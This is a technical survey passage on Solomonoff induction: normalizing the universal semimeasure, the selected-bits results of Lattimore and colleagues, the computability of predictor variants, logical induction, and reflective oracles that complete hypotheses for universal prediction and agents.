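Together, these show that putting x in front of z multiplies the probability of the next bit by at most a constant times 2^(K(x) + K(length of x)). We know x before choosing z, so we can choose an n large enough to outweigh this factor. Repeating this gives an infinite sequence ω on which L comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often.

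The ratio of M_norm to M therefore grows without limit along ω, which makes ω an example of what Solovay's objection describes.

### Adding the copying rule

So far ω follows no rule, so Lattimore and colleagues write every bit twice, turning 011… into 001111…. The doubled sequence follows the copying rule, but they must also show that probability is still missing at the even positions.

We can change each program to print every bit twice, but to delay the second copy until the original program produces another bit. For example, a program that prints 011 and then stops becomes one that prints 00111 and stops before the second copy of the last bit. Every program that stops after a beginning of ω therefore has a counterpart that stops before an even bit of the doubled sequence. The counterparts' total probability is at least a constant times that of the originals.

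To compare this with the total probability of the doubled history, we can delete every second bit from the output of the programs that print it. This turns them into programs for the original history, so the doubled history's probability is at most a constant times the original's. Therefore, L before an even bit is at least some constant times the corresponding L on ω.

L on ω repeatedly comes close to one, so the unassigned probability exceeds a fixed positive amount at infinitely many even positions. M's probability for the correct bit therefore cannot tend to one, even though every even bit follows the rule.

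Chiang and Wyeth, in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, interpret this as evidence that M cannot make full use of "sleeping experts", which make predictions only at some steps.

### How far this supports normalization

Lattimore and colleagues add that M's probability for the correct bit stays above a positive constant. This follows from changing each program so that, whenever the rule makes a prediction, the program prints it immediately and ignores the original program's bit at that position. If a program printed the history h, its changed version prints hr. M(hr) is therefore at least M(h) times a constant of order 2^(−K(f)).

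The probability of the wrong bit tends to zero, so M eventually gives the correct bit the higher probability at every position where the rule applies. Normalization doesn't change the ratio between the two bits' probabilities, so the same bit is always more likely under both M and M_norm. Someone who only needs a best guess therefore has no reason to normalize.

The difference matters when a decision depends on the size of the probability. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the next even bit is a correct copy. From some point on, a user who relies on M_norm buys every such ticket, while a user who relies on M may refuse infinitely many, although each would have paid.

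Whether M's probability falls below 0.4 depends on the universal machine. Some machines give 99% of their weight to programs that print each copy immediately, so M's probability for the correct copy is always at least 0.99. Others give nearly all their weight to programs that delay the copy, and M's probability for the correct bit then comes close to zero infinitely often on some sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure does not occur for some universal semimeasures, if the definition of M includes every semimeasure that dominates all the lower semicomputable ones.

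The failure also requires very unusual odd-numbered bits. If they come from a fair coin, a computable measure generates the whole sequence, and M learns the copying rule with probability one. The proof uses a sequence in which each bit is chosen to work against M's estimates, so the result is most relevant when an opponent who can compute M chooses the inputs.

On Campbell's reading, M keeps assigning substantial probability to the sequence ending, even though it never ends. The theorem is therefore a reason to normalize only if the user knows that another bit is coming or does not care whether the sequence ends.

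It matters how we make the probabilities add up to one. If we split the unassigned probability evenly between 0 and 1, the wrong bit receives at least L/2, which does not tend to zero on the doubled sequence. Solomonoff normalization works because it divides the unassigned probability in proportion to probabilities that already favour the correct bit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a selected-bits theorem for a completion that uses a reflective oracle.

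For classification, one can also avoid the problem without normalizing. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider predictors that take the inputs as given and assign probabilities only to the labels. If a k-bit program computes the labels, the corresponding hypothesis predicts every label with certainty, whatever the inputs are. A universal predictor of this type dominates that hypothesis, so the predictor's total error on the labels is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even if it leaves some probability unassigned.

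This method works only if we know in advance which bits are inputs. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, but it must predict everything it observes. If some of its observations follow a rule and others are arbitrary, it still faces the original problem.

### How fast M_norm learns

For a computable sequence with a k-bit description, M's total error over all positions is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no similar limit holds for M_norm on selected bits. Even for the copying rule, its total error on the even bits is infinite on some sequences. Lattimore and colleagues had thought the total error on selected bits might be at most a constant times K(f).

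The total can grow very slowly. On some sequences it is at least of order log N / log log N for infinitely many lengths N. This is only about 6 for a billion bits, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant. For any fixed rule, the total is at most of order (log N)² (log log N)².

The sum of the squared errors is finite, and so is the sum of the errors raised to any power above one. But the known bound for squared errors grows exponentially with k, the length of the program that checks the rule, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound exists. They prove a polynomial bound for classification, provided that the program for the labels runs within a fixed computable time limit. For k = 100, the general bound on the squared errors is about 10^68 and the classification bound is about 2 billion, ignoring constants.

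The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced. Alice places weights totaling at most one on strings. Bob assigns probabilities to strings as a semimeasure, so the probabilities of 00 and 01, for example, add up to at most the probability of 0. Both players can raise their numbers but never lower them. In the simplest version, Alice wins if the ratios of her weights to Bob's probabilities add up to more than one along some branch. Her weights represent the probability of breaking the rule after each string, and the ratios represent the predictor's errors.

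Alice first gives 0 and 00 a weight of 1/4 each. If Bob gives 0 a probability above 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for 1, so Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on 1 and wins. Otherwise, Bob can keep the sum to one only by giving both 0 and 00 exactly 1/2. This leaves at most 1/2 for 01, where Alice puts her remaining 1/2. Even if Bob raises the probability of 0 to one, the ratios at 0 and 01 are at least 1/4 and 1, so their sum is at least 5/4.

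If Bob knew all of Alice's weights in advance, he could divide his probability in proportion to the weight on each branch and keep every sum at or below one. He loses because he must commit probability before he knows where he will need it. M has the same limitation because its estimates can only rise. Andreev and Kumok show that if the predictor can use an oracle for the halting problem, the corresponding sum has a fixed limit on all sequences.

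An infinite total error limits how confident M_norm can become about a rule. Suppose every even bit is 0. On some such sequences, M_norm's probability that the next even bit is 1 tends to zero, but the product of its probabilities for all later even bits is zero, however late we start. When every bit is 0, the corresponding product tends to one as we start later.

Hutter made a related conjecture about computable sequences, that normalization would not remove M's relatively large errors at positions with short descriptions. At position t, M gives the wrong bit a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(t)), because a program that contains a description of t can print the first t − 1 bits correctly and then the wrong one. Normalization can only increase this probability, so the conjecture holds for any one computable sequence.

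### Rules that give probabilities

Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether M_norm can learn a rule that gives only probabilities, such as a 90% chance that each even bit copies the odd bit before it. Their proof does not extend to this case, because no single bit can break such a rule, so there is no first violation at which to cut off a program's output.

The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* contains a simple version of the problem. The odd bits come from a fair coin, and an adversary who has seen all the earlier bits chooses the even ones in an uncomputable way. The question is whether the predicted probability of a 1 at the odd positions converges to one half. Kusum proves that it does for the predictor completed with a reflective oracle, but notes that this does not settle the question for the ordinary predictor.

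## What each rule costs to compute, 2015

Normalization lets a predictor learn partial rules that M can miss, but it would be less useful if M_norm were much harder to approximate than M. Both are uncomputable, but some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others. In 2015 Leike and Hutter worked out how hard each of the main versions of Solomonoff's predictor is to approximate. By their measure, predicting with M_norm is no harder than predicting with M, while discarding every program that ever stops is strictly harder.

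### Counting the searches

Logicians rank uncomputable questions by the arithmetical hierarchy, which counts the unbounded searches in a question. "Will this program print another symbol?" contains one search, for a later step at which the program prints. Running the program will eventually confirm a yes, but can never confirm a no. For the opposite question, "Will it stay silent at every later step?", running the program can confirm only a no.

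A program prints infinitely many symbols if, for every number n, there is a step by which it has printed n symbols. Checking this involves two nested searches, one over n and one over steps. Running the program can neither confirm nor refute it, because a program that has printed a million symbols may stop, and one that has printed nothing for a year may start again.

We rank a probability by asking whether it exceeds a given fraction q. M(x) exceeds q if the running total of program weights passes q at some step. A single search will find that step if it exists, so M is lower semicomputable.

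The next class is the limit computable quantities, for which an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value. The guesses may go up and down, and nobody can tell how close they are. For example, we can guess that a program will not print another symbol, and change the guess if it does. The limit computable quantities are also the ones a machine could compute to any precision if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program halts.

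No guessing procedure always settles on the right answer to whether a program prints forever. Given any guessing procedure, we can write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code. The program prints a symbol whenever the current guess is "stops printing" and waits while the guess is "prints forever". If the guesses settle on "stops printing", the program prints forever, and if they settle on "prints forever", it stops printing.

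In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything harder. They find that whether AIXI's values meet this standard depends on how one defines them.

### Keeping only the programs that print forever

The measure mixture gives a string x the limit of the total probability that M assigns to its continuations as they get longer.

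Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2013), in *Randomness and Semi-measures*, picture a semimeasure as one unit of flow entering a branching network. At each history, some of the flow goes to 0, some goes to 1, and the rest leaks out. The limit includes only the flow that never leaks out.

In Hay's coin-flipping example, a quarter of the remaining probability is lost at each step, so (3/4)^n remains after n symbols, which tends to zero. Solomonoff normalization still gives the symbols probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. For M, the remaining probability has a positive limit because some programs print forever.

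Every continuation of x starts with 0 or 1, so the limit for x equals the limit for x0 plus the limit for x1, and no probability is missing after any history. The only shortfall is at the start, where the empty string has a value c below one. This c is the probability that the universal machine prints infinitely many symbols when its input is coin flips. Dividing every value by c gives an ordinary measure and does not change the predictions, because c cancels out of each next-symbol probability. M_norm, by contrast, needs a new factor at every step.

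Suppose that, in the three-program example, A (weight 0.3) prints a million zeros and then stops, B (0.2) prints 1s forever, and C (0.5) prints nothing. The total weight of the continuations is 0.5 for lengths up to a million and 0.2 after that. The measure mixture uses the final 0.2, so it gives A no weight even for the first zero, while normalization uses the 0.5. Predicting even one bit with the measure mixture therefore requires knowing each program's entire future output.

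In return, it adds little accuracy in the worst case. It still dominates every computable measure with at least the same weight as M does, because a computable measure has no leaks. Dividing by c then lowers the guaranteed limit on the total extra log loss by log₂(1/c) bits, which is one bit over the whole sequence if the universal machine prints forever with probability one half.

### The costs compared

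The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for the probability of a string and for the probability of a continuation given the history, which is needed for prediction.

| Predictor | Probability of a string | Probability given the history |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| M_norm | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Measure mixture | Not limit computable, but approximable from above with a halting oracle | Not limit computable, even from above or below with a halting oracle |
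| Rescaled measure mixture | Same as the entry above right | Same as the entry above right |

For both forms of the measure mixture, an algorithm with a halting oracle can still approximate the values in the last column through guesses that may rise and fall as they converge.

The limit computable entries follow from the approximation of M from below. We run all programs in parallel, keep estimates of M(x), M(x0) and M(x1), and recompute the predictions as the estimates rise. For example:

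| Stage | M(x) | M(x0) | M(x1) | M's probability of 0 | M_norm's probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Successive estimates of M only rise, but the predictions computed from them can rise or fall. Both predictions still converge, because the estimates converge and the denominators stay above zero. The same computation works for both rules, except that the denominator is M(x) for M and M(x0) + M(x1) for M_norm.

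Neither predictor is computable, because Putnam's construction would then produce a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

M's next-symbol probabilities are not lower semicomputable either, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If they were lower semicomputable, an algorithm could build a sequence by adding 1s until it confirmed that M gives another 1 a probability above one half, then adding a 0, and repeating. Each confirmation would eventually come, because M learns any computable sequence, including one that ends in 1s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give every 0 in it a probability below one half, which contradicts M's ability to learn it.

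Leike and Hutter's original proof relied on Lattimore and colleagues' result. If M's next-symbol probabilities were lower semicomputable, M would learn the copying rule on every sequence that obeys it. M fails to learn the rule on some of these sequences, so its next-symbol probabilities are not lower semicomputable.

### Why "forever" costs more than "next"

Leike and Hutter show that the measure mixture is not limit computable by building a universal machine on which the mixture's values encode answers to questions with two nested searches, such as whether the nth program prints forever. For each n, the machine has a special program of weight 2^(−(n+2)) that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, and then another zero each time the nth program prints a symbol. All other programs come in pairs of equal weight whose outputs are the same except that 0s and 1s are swapped.

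For n = 3, the measure mixture gives 11110 and 00001 the same probability if the third program eventually stops, and gives 11110 an extra 1/32 if it prints forever. An algorithm whose guesses converged to these probabilities would settle, for every n, whether the nth program prints forever, and no algorithm can do that. The proof covers only this special kind of universal machine, but Leike and Hutter expect the result to hold for all universal machines.

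Sometimes only the scaling constant is hard to compute. Bienvenu and colleagues construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose surviving flow is a constant α times the fair-coin distribution. The digits of α encode which programs halt on every input, so α cannot be computed even with a halting oracle. But dividing by α leaves a predictor that always gives each bit probability one half. On Leike and Hutter's machine, the predictor is still hard to compute after rescaling.

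A predictor's probabilities can add up to one and the predictor can still be limit computable. Splitting M's unassigned probability evenly between 0 and 1 gives such a predictor, because we can recompute the split from each new set of estimates. Some reflective oracles, which provide another kind of completion, are limit computable too. The measure mixture is harder to compute because it depends on whether programs ever stop, while these other rules depend on what programs print at the next step.

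Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts a limit computable predictor like M_norm should not mix all the limit computable measures instead. One reason is that the mixture could not itself be limit computable, because Hutter proved that no limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable measures. M_norm covers fewer hypotheses but can still be approximated.

For some agents, normalization also improves decisions without making them harder to compute. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that seeks information by choosing the action whose next observation has the highest entropy, in one of two equally likely environments. After action α, one environment shows 0 with probability 0.1, the other shows 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the sequence ends. After action β, both show 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise the sequence ends. Only α can distinguish the environments, but without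 normalization α scores 0.43 bits and β scores 0.5, so the agent chooses β. With normalization, α scores 1 bit and β scores 0, so the agent chooses α.

### Programs that have not printed yet

Limit computability guarantees good predictions only after an unknown amount of computing, but a user has to stop at some point. Sterkenburg sees this as a serious objection. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which cannot be universal. If no algorithm can decide when to stop, the predictor is not really usable.

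*Relativized depth* (2021) gives a result about time limits in a simpler setting, where a semimeasure assigns weights to complete finite strings. Cutting off the universal semimeasure at any computable time limit gives a computable semimeasure, and for every computable semimeasure there is a computable time limit at which the cut-off version dominates it. No single computable limit is enough for all of them.

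Stopping early creates another gap, from programs that would print their next symbol if given more time. Suppose A prints its next bit after a thousand steps and B after a million. If we stop after ten thousand steps, we assign 0.3 to 0 and nothing to 1, leaving 0.7 unassigned. Of this, 0.5 belongs to C, which will never print, and 0.2 to B, which is slow, but no general method can tell these two cases apart.

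Normalizing at this point gives 0 a probability of 1, although the eventual value is 0.6. A user who normalizes now would pay 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next bit is 0, but would refuse the same ticket after a million steps. Leaving the gap open gives only a range for 0, from 0.3 to 1, which includes 0.6. M and M_norm are equally hard to approximate in the limit, but normalizing early can produce unjustified confidence in whatever the fastest programs print.

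Wyeth suggests in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that we could treat late programs like silent ones, as making no prediction. This avoids the need to tell them apart, but it ignores what we may know about an unfinished computation. Suppose a slow program will print 1 if a distant decimal digit of π is a 7, and 0 otherwise. Without computing the digit, we can reasonably give 1 a probability of about 10%. Wyeth suspects that the suggestion is only "a poor man's logical induction", and that using the structure of running computations and the relationships among them would work much better.

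### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will print, and revises those probabilities every day. The probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if it is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

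This requirement produces predictions even for unfinished programs. For each program in an efficiently generated list, exactly one of three statements is true: its next bit is 0, its next bit is 1, or it never prints another bit. If the prices of shares in these statements repeatedly totaled less than one by some fixed margin, a trader could buy all three shares each time and make a sure profit. So when n is large, the day-n prices for the nth program total nearly one, even if running that program would take far longer. The prices can also reflect statistical patterns, such as the 10% frequency of 7s in π, if no efficient method predicts the digits better.

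A logical inductor can also predict ordinary data. Take a list of yes-or-no symbols b₁, b₂, … that the axioms never mention. For a string σ of n bits, let P∞(σ) be the limit, as the days pass, of the price of the statement that b₁ to bₙ have the values given by σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any universal semimeasure M there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string σ,

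P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ).

The proof uses traders who each have $1 to spend. For each number k, one trader buys shares in a string whenever the string's price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the rising estimate of its probability under M. If the theorem were false, the average payout of these purchases, weighted by M, would reach at least k + 1. At least one possible sequence of bits must then pay that much, and the axioms cannot rule out that sequence because they do not contain the symbols. Since k can be any number, the possible profits have no limit, which contradicts how the algorithm sets prices.

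P∞ is a measure, so it leaves no probability unassigned. Like M_norm, it is limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Both dominate M, so dominance alone gives no reason to prefer P∞ to M_norm.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the dominance is strict, meaning that for every positive C, some string σ has P∞(σ) > C · M(σ). The sequences of Lattimore and colleagues show that M_norm also has this property. The proof for P∞ uses different sequences, whose nth bit must equal the nth program's output if that output is 0 or 1, and can be either 0 or 1 otherwise. P∞ gives the set of all such sequences a positive probability, but M cannot, because a majority vote weighted by M would then compute one of them, and none is computable.

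The rule behind these sequences runs forever on some of the bits it leaves free, so the selected-bits theorem for M_norm does not cover it. P∞ learns the rule on nearly all of these sequences, if we measure "nearly all" by P∞ itself. This result does not settle what happens on the exceptions or whether M_norm can learn such rules.

These results concern the limit of the prices, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price on the 23rd day to zero and still have a logical inductor. They also describe the algorithm as impractical.

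## Completing every hypothesis with a reflective oracle, from 2014

The guarantees for universal predictors do not cover a world that contains the predictor. M belongs to the class of semimeasures that it mixes, but no program can compute its next-symbol probabilities. A world that reacts to these probabilities, for example by always producing the bit to which M assigns the lower probability, is therefore outside the class, and the convergence theorem does not apply to it. For the same reason, AIXI has no hypothesis that describes a game against another AIXI. In 2014 and 2015, researchers found a solution to this problem that also fills in the missing probability.

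A halting oracle does not solve the problem. It lets a predictor work out what every ordinary program will do, but a world that contains this predictor must contain the oracle too. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one. Kusum states more generally that machines with any oracle that never randomizes cannot compute the next-symbol probabilities of the universal predictor for their own class. A stronger oracle can compute them, but machines with the stronger oracle form a larger class with its own universal predictor, which they cannot compute.

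A reflective oracle answers some questions at random to avoid a contradiction. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) shows how the contradiction arises for an oracle that predicts the output of every machine using that same oracle, and returns an arbitrary answer only if the machine runs forever. A machine can query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. This machine always halts, so the oracle has to predict its output correctly, but both 0 and 1 are wrong.

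### From discarding programs to filling the gap

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed reflective oracles in a series of forum posts. According to jessicata's *Forum Digest* (2015), the series began with a logical definition of truth, and Paul Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead.

The first version of the oracle answered 0 to every question about a program unless the program was certain to halt whatever answers it received. A predictor could therefore test each program and discard those that might stall, much as the measure mixture does. Like that mixture, this oracle is not limit computable, because it can decide whether a coin-flipping program halts with probability one. One can change the program so that it outputs 1 if it ever halts, then ask the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is above zero. The oracle answers 1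 if the program halts with probability one, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether a program halts with probability one involves two nested searches, since for every margin, however small, there must be a step by which the halting probability is within that margin of one.

*Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, January 2015) replaced the test with a completion. The new oracle treats every machine as if it printed an infinite sequence. As long as the machine keeps printing, the oracle's probabilities must follow the machine's real output. If the machine stalls, the oracle continues the sequence with an arbitrary fixed distribution.

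With a reflective oracle, a universal predictor takes only a few lines to define. A machine picks another machine at random, favouring short ones, and runs it. The predictor asks the oracle about the output of this whole procedure, and the oracle fills in the rest if the chosen machine stalls. A test for stalling is no longer available, because a machine could apply the test to itself and stall only if the test showed that it would not.

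Fallenstein soon simplified the setup in *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*. Each hypothesis is now a machine that reads the history and outputs only the next bit, so the oracle only has to answer questions about one bit at a time. The later papers use this form.

### One number for each machine and history

Suppose that after some history, a machine outputs 1 with probability a and 0 with probability b. The remaining 1 − a − b is the probability that it outputs neither. A reflective oracle has a number q for this machine and history, with

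a ≤ q ≤ 1 − b.

Each question to the oracle names a machine, a history and a fraction p, and asks whether q, the probability of a 1, is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random, with any fixed odds and a fresh draw each time. The machine may itself use the oracle, including for questions about itself.

The completed machine assigns probability q to 1 and 1 − q to 0, which add up to one. Neither is lower than the probability the original machine gave that bit. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives an ordinary measure.

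For example, let a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Half the probability is missing, and q may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Solomonoff normalization would choose 0.4, but a reflective oracle need not. Suppose that its choice is 0.6. A machine can find this number by binary search:

| Is q greater than | Answer | Remaining range for q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | No | 0.5 to 0.625 |
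| 0.5625 | Yes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Ten questions narrow the range to less than 0.001. If a question uses q itself as the threshold, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of the new range either way, so the search still converges to it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition, in which the oracle may answer at random for any p between a and 1 − b. The binary search can then end at a different number each time, and the completed probability is the average result. If a machine never outputs anything, an oracle could answer every question about it by flipping a fair coin. The search would then end at a uniformly random point between 0 and 1, so the completed probability of a 1 would be one half.

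In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues return to a single committed q, partly because the looser definition is hard to extend beyond two symbols. With a larger alphabet, their oracle has one such number for each symbol, and these add up to one.

### Machines that ask about themselves

The machine described earlier does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle about whether q, its own probability of outputting 1, is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If q were above one half, the answer would be yes and the machine would always output 0, which requires q = 0. If q were below one half, the machine would always output 1, which requires q = 1. So q is exactly one half, and the oracle must answer this query with a fair coin. The machine always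 halts, so no probability is missing and every reflective oracle gives it the same q.

Self-reference also limits how an oracle can fill gaps. No reflective oracle can choose q by Solomonoff normalization for every machine, though that may seem the natural choice. Take a machine that outputs 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise, it queries the oracle on whether its own q is greater than 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6 from below, and outputs 1 as soon as an answer is no.

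- If q is below 0.6, the machine eventually receives a no. It then outputs 1 with total probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, so q must be 3/4, which is not below 0.6.
- If q is 0.6 or more, every answer is yes and the search never ends. The machine outputs 0 and 1 with probability 1/4 each, so normalization requires q = 1/2, which is below 0.6.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by choosing a q between 0.6 and 0.75. Splitting the missing probability evenly fails as normalization does, because it also requires q to be one half in the second case. By changing the limit of 0.6, or by making the machine output 0 when it finds that q is too high, we can defeat any formula that calculates q from a and b alone. An oracle that covers such machines must therefore sometimes treat two machines with the same output probabilities differently.

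### Why reflective oracles exist

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that at least one reflective oracle exists. Imagine an infinite table that gives a value between 0 and 1 to every machine at every stage of its computation, and an answer probability to every possible question. We can revise each entry using the others:

- A machine that has output 1 gets the value 1, and one that has output 0 gets the value 0.
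- A machine about to flip a fair coin gets the average of the values for the two stages that could follow.
- A machine about to ask the oracle a question gets a similar average, weighted by the table's answer probability for that question.
- A question gets the answer 1 if the machine's value is above p and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any answer probability will do.

A generalization of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table can stay the same under this revision. That table's answer probabilities form a reflective oracle, and the value of each machine at its start is that machine's q.

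The arbitrariness comes from machines that run forever. If stage A of a computation leads to stage B, and B leads back to A, the revision requires only that A and B have the same value. That value could be 0.37 or 0.9.

This proof gives no method for finding the table, and it was at first unclear whether any reflective oracle was limit computable. Leike and colleagues found one with a systematic search. They list all questions in order. At level k, a candidate assigns answer probabilities to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). To test a candidate, they run the machines in those questions for k steps and reject the candidate if an answer conflicts with the output probabilities found so far. They try to extend a surviving candidate to the next level, and go back a level if none of its extensions survives.

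The search never runs out of candidates, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a candidate at every level that is never ruled out. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search changes its choice at that level only finitely often, and the answers converge. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to oracles with a single committed q and to larger alphabets.

A reflective oracle can therefore be limit computable, like M_norm, so it cannot serve as a halting oracle. Suppose a machine could decide halting with any reflective oracle. A halting oracle can compute everything that is limit computable, so the machine could calculate the limit computable oracle's answer about its own output without querying the oracle, and then output the opposite. Its behaviour would not be random, so the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by flipping a coin. Answering at random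 removes just enough information from the oracle to prevent a machine from deciding halting.

### What depends on the choice of oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and they differ on some machines and agree on others.

| Kind of machine | Value of q under a given oracle | Can q differ between oracles? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts with probability one and never uses the oracle | Exactly a | No |
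| Halts with probability one and uses the oracle | Exactly a | Sometimes |
| May fail to halt | Between a and 1 − b | Usually |

The first row covers the computable measures, the hypotheses that matter most in ordinary prediction, and completion does not change them. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for every computable measure there is a machine whose completion is that measure, whichever reflective oracle we choose.

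In the second row, the oracle adds nothing to the machine's output probabilities, but its answers can affect what the machine does. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes. Then q can be 0, 1 or one half, and each value is self-consistent. Games can also have several self-consistent outcomes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano build players that use the oracle to find their best action, and show that these players always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. For each equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. For example, if two drivers must keep to the same side of the road, one oracle makes them both keep left and another makes them both keep right.

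The last row contains the programs that cause the missing probability. If a machine never uses the oracle and never outputs anything, q can be any number from 0 to 1. Wyeth and colleagues note that the same oracle can complete two such machines differently, even though both output 0 and 1 with probability zero. The completion therefore depends on the machine's code as well as its output probabilities.

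### A universal predictor inside its own class

We can fix one reflective oracle and complete every machine that uses it. Every machine then defines a measure, so we can list this class of measures by listing the machines' codes, which we can't do for the class of computable measures.

Leike and colleagues mix the class in the usual way, with weight 2^(−K(T)) for each machine T. These weights sum to less than one, and a machine can approximate them only from below. A machine that draws its next bit from the mixture may therefore output nothing. But this machine has access to the oracle, so the oracle completes it too. The result is a universal predictor, ξ, that belongs to the class and, for every T, gives each string at least 2^(−K(T)) times the probability that the completed T gives it. The definition is not circular, because updating the weights after a history requires only the values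 of ξ for shorter histories.

In an earlier version by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, the predictor draws a machine at random, accepts it with the probability that the machine would have produced the history, and starts again if it rejects it. It then outputs the accepted machine's next bit. According to a later comment on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, this works only if one can compute the machines' weights to any desired precision, which rules out weights of 2^(−K(T)).

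Since ξ dominates the whole class, the convergence theorem applies even to a world that contains ξ. One such world produces the bit ξ considers less likely. Whenever ξ gives a 1 a probability other than one half, the world's next bit is certain and the prediction is off by at least one half. If the world takes 100 bits to describe, the bound on the total squared error limits this to about 139 times on average. After that, ξ predicts exactly one half, and the oracle's random answers decide the bits.

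Kusum proves more generally that any measure computable from ξ's predictions belongs to the class. A hypothesis can therefore use ξ's predictions at some steps and its own rule at others, and her selected-bits theorem depends on this. She also constructs a universal predictor for which the converse holds, so every hypothesis in the class is computable from that predictor's predictions.

This closure depends on machines being able to use each other's completed predictions. If a completed prediction gives probability q to a 1, a machine can draw a bit with that probability by asking the oracle, without running the other machine and risking stalling with it. It asks whether q is greater than 0.5 and flips a coin. On heads, it outputs the answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it repeats with the midpoint of the remaining half, which is 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no. If q is 0.6, it outputs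 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, which is 0.6. The procedure halts with probability one, so completing it leaves its output probabilities unchanged.

Suppose two predictors both use a stalled machine to forecast a third party, and also forecast each other. If one gave a probability of 0.3 that the stalled machine's next bit is 1, and the other gave 0.6, each would be wrong about the other. With a shared oracle, both use the same q. Leike and colleagues call the completion consistent for this reason, and consider it especially important for a universal machine that runs all the others.

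### Silent programs that keep their weight

The drawback of this arrangement is that stalled programs stay in the mixture. In the three-program example, A has weight 0.3 and prints 0, B has weight 0.2 and prints 1, and C has weight 0.5 and never prints again. If the oracle gives C's next bit a 0.9 probability of being 1, the mixture's probability of a 1 is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, compared with 0.4 under Solomonoff normalization.

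If the next bit is 1, A's weight becomes 0, B's becomes 0.31 and C's becomes 0.69. Under M, C's weight would have fallen to 0 as soon as any bit arrived. Under completion, Bayes' rule raises C's weight because of a prediction that came from the oracle, and C can keep gaining weight if the oracle's later predictions for it happen to be accurate. Someone who could choose the oracle could therefore choose C's predictions.

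If the true source is a completed machine T, the total log loss of ξ exceeds that of T by at most K(T) bits, however the oracle completes the stalled programs. In the example, C can keep its weight only by continuing to predict about as well as B. But the invented predictions can still make ξ less accurate early on, and the bound does not apply to questions that the data never test.

### Agents whose environment never stops

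Such questions matter more for agents, which must compare actions they may never take. Leike and colleagues turn each machine into an environment by encoding every percept (an observation and a reward) as a string of bits. The machine reads the history and the agent's latest action, then outputs the next percept bit by bit, and the oracle completes each bit. Every environment therefore returns a percept after every action, so the interaction never ends. If an ending matters to the agent, an ordinary percept has to represent it.

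Completion makes good decisions easier to compute. Since no probability is missing, a machine with the oracle can calculate the value of an action to any precision. To choose between actions α and β, the agent asks about a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of α − value of β + 1)/2,

where values lie between 0 and 1. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, this probability is 0.6. The agent asks whether it is greater than one half, receives a yes and takes α. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. An optimal policy is thus computable with the oracle and can be limit computable, whereas Leike and colleagues note that optimal policies for arbitrary semicomputable environments are not.

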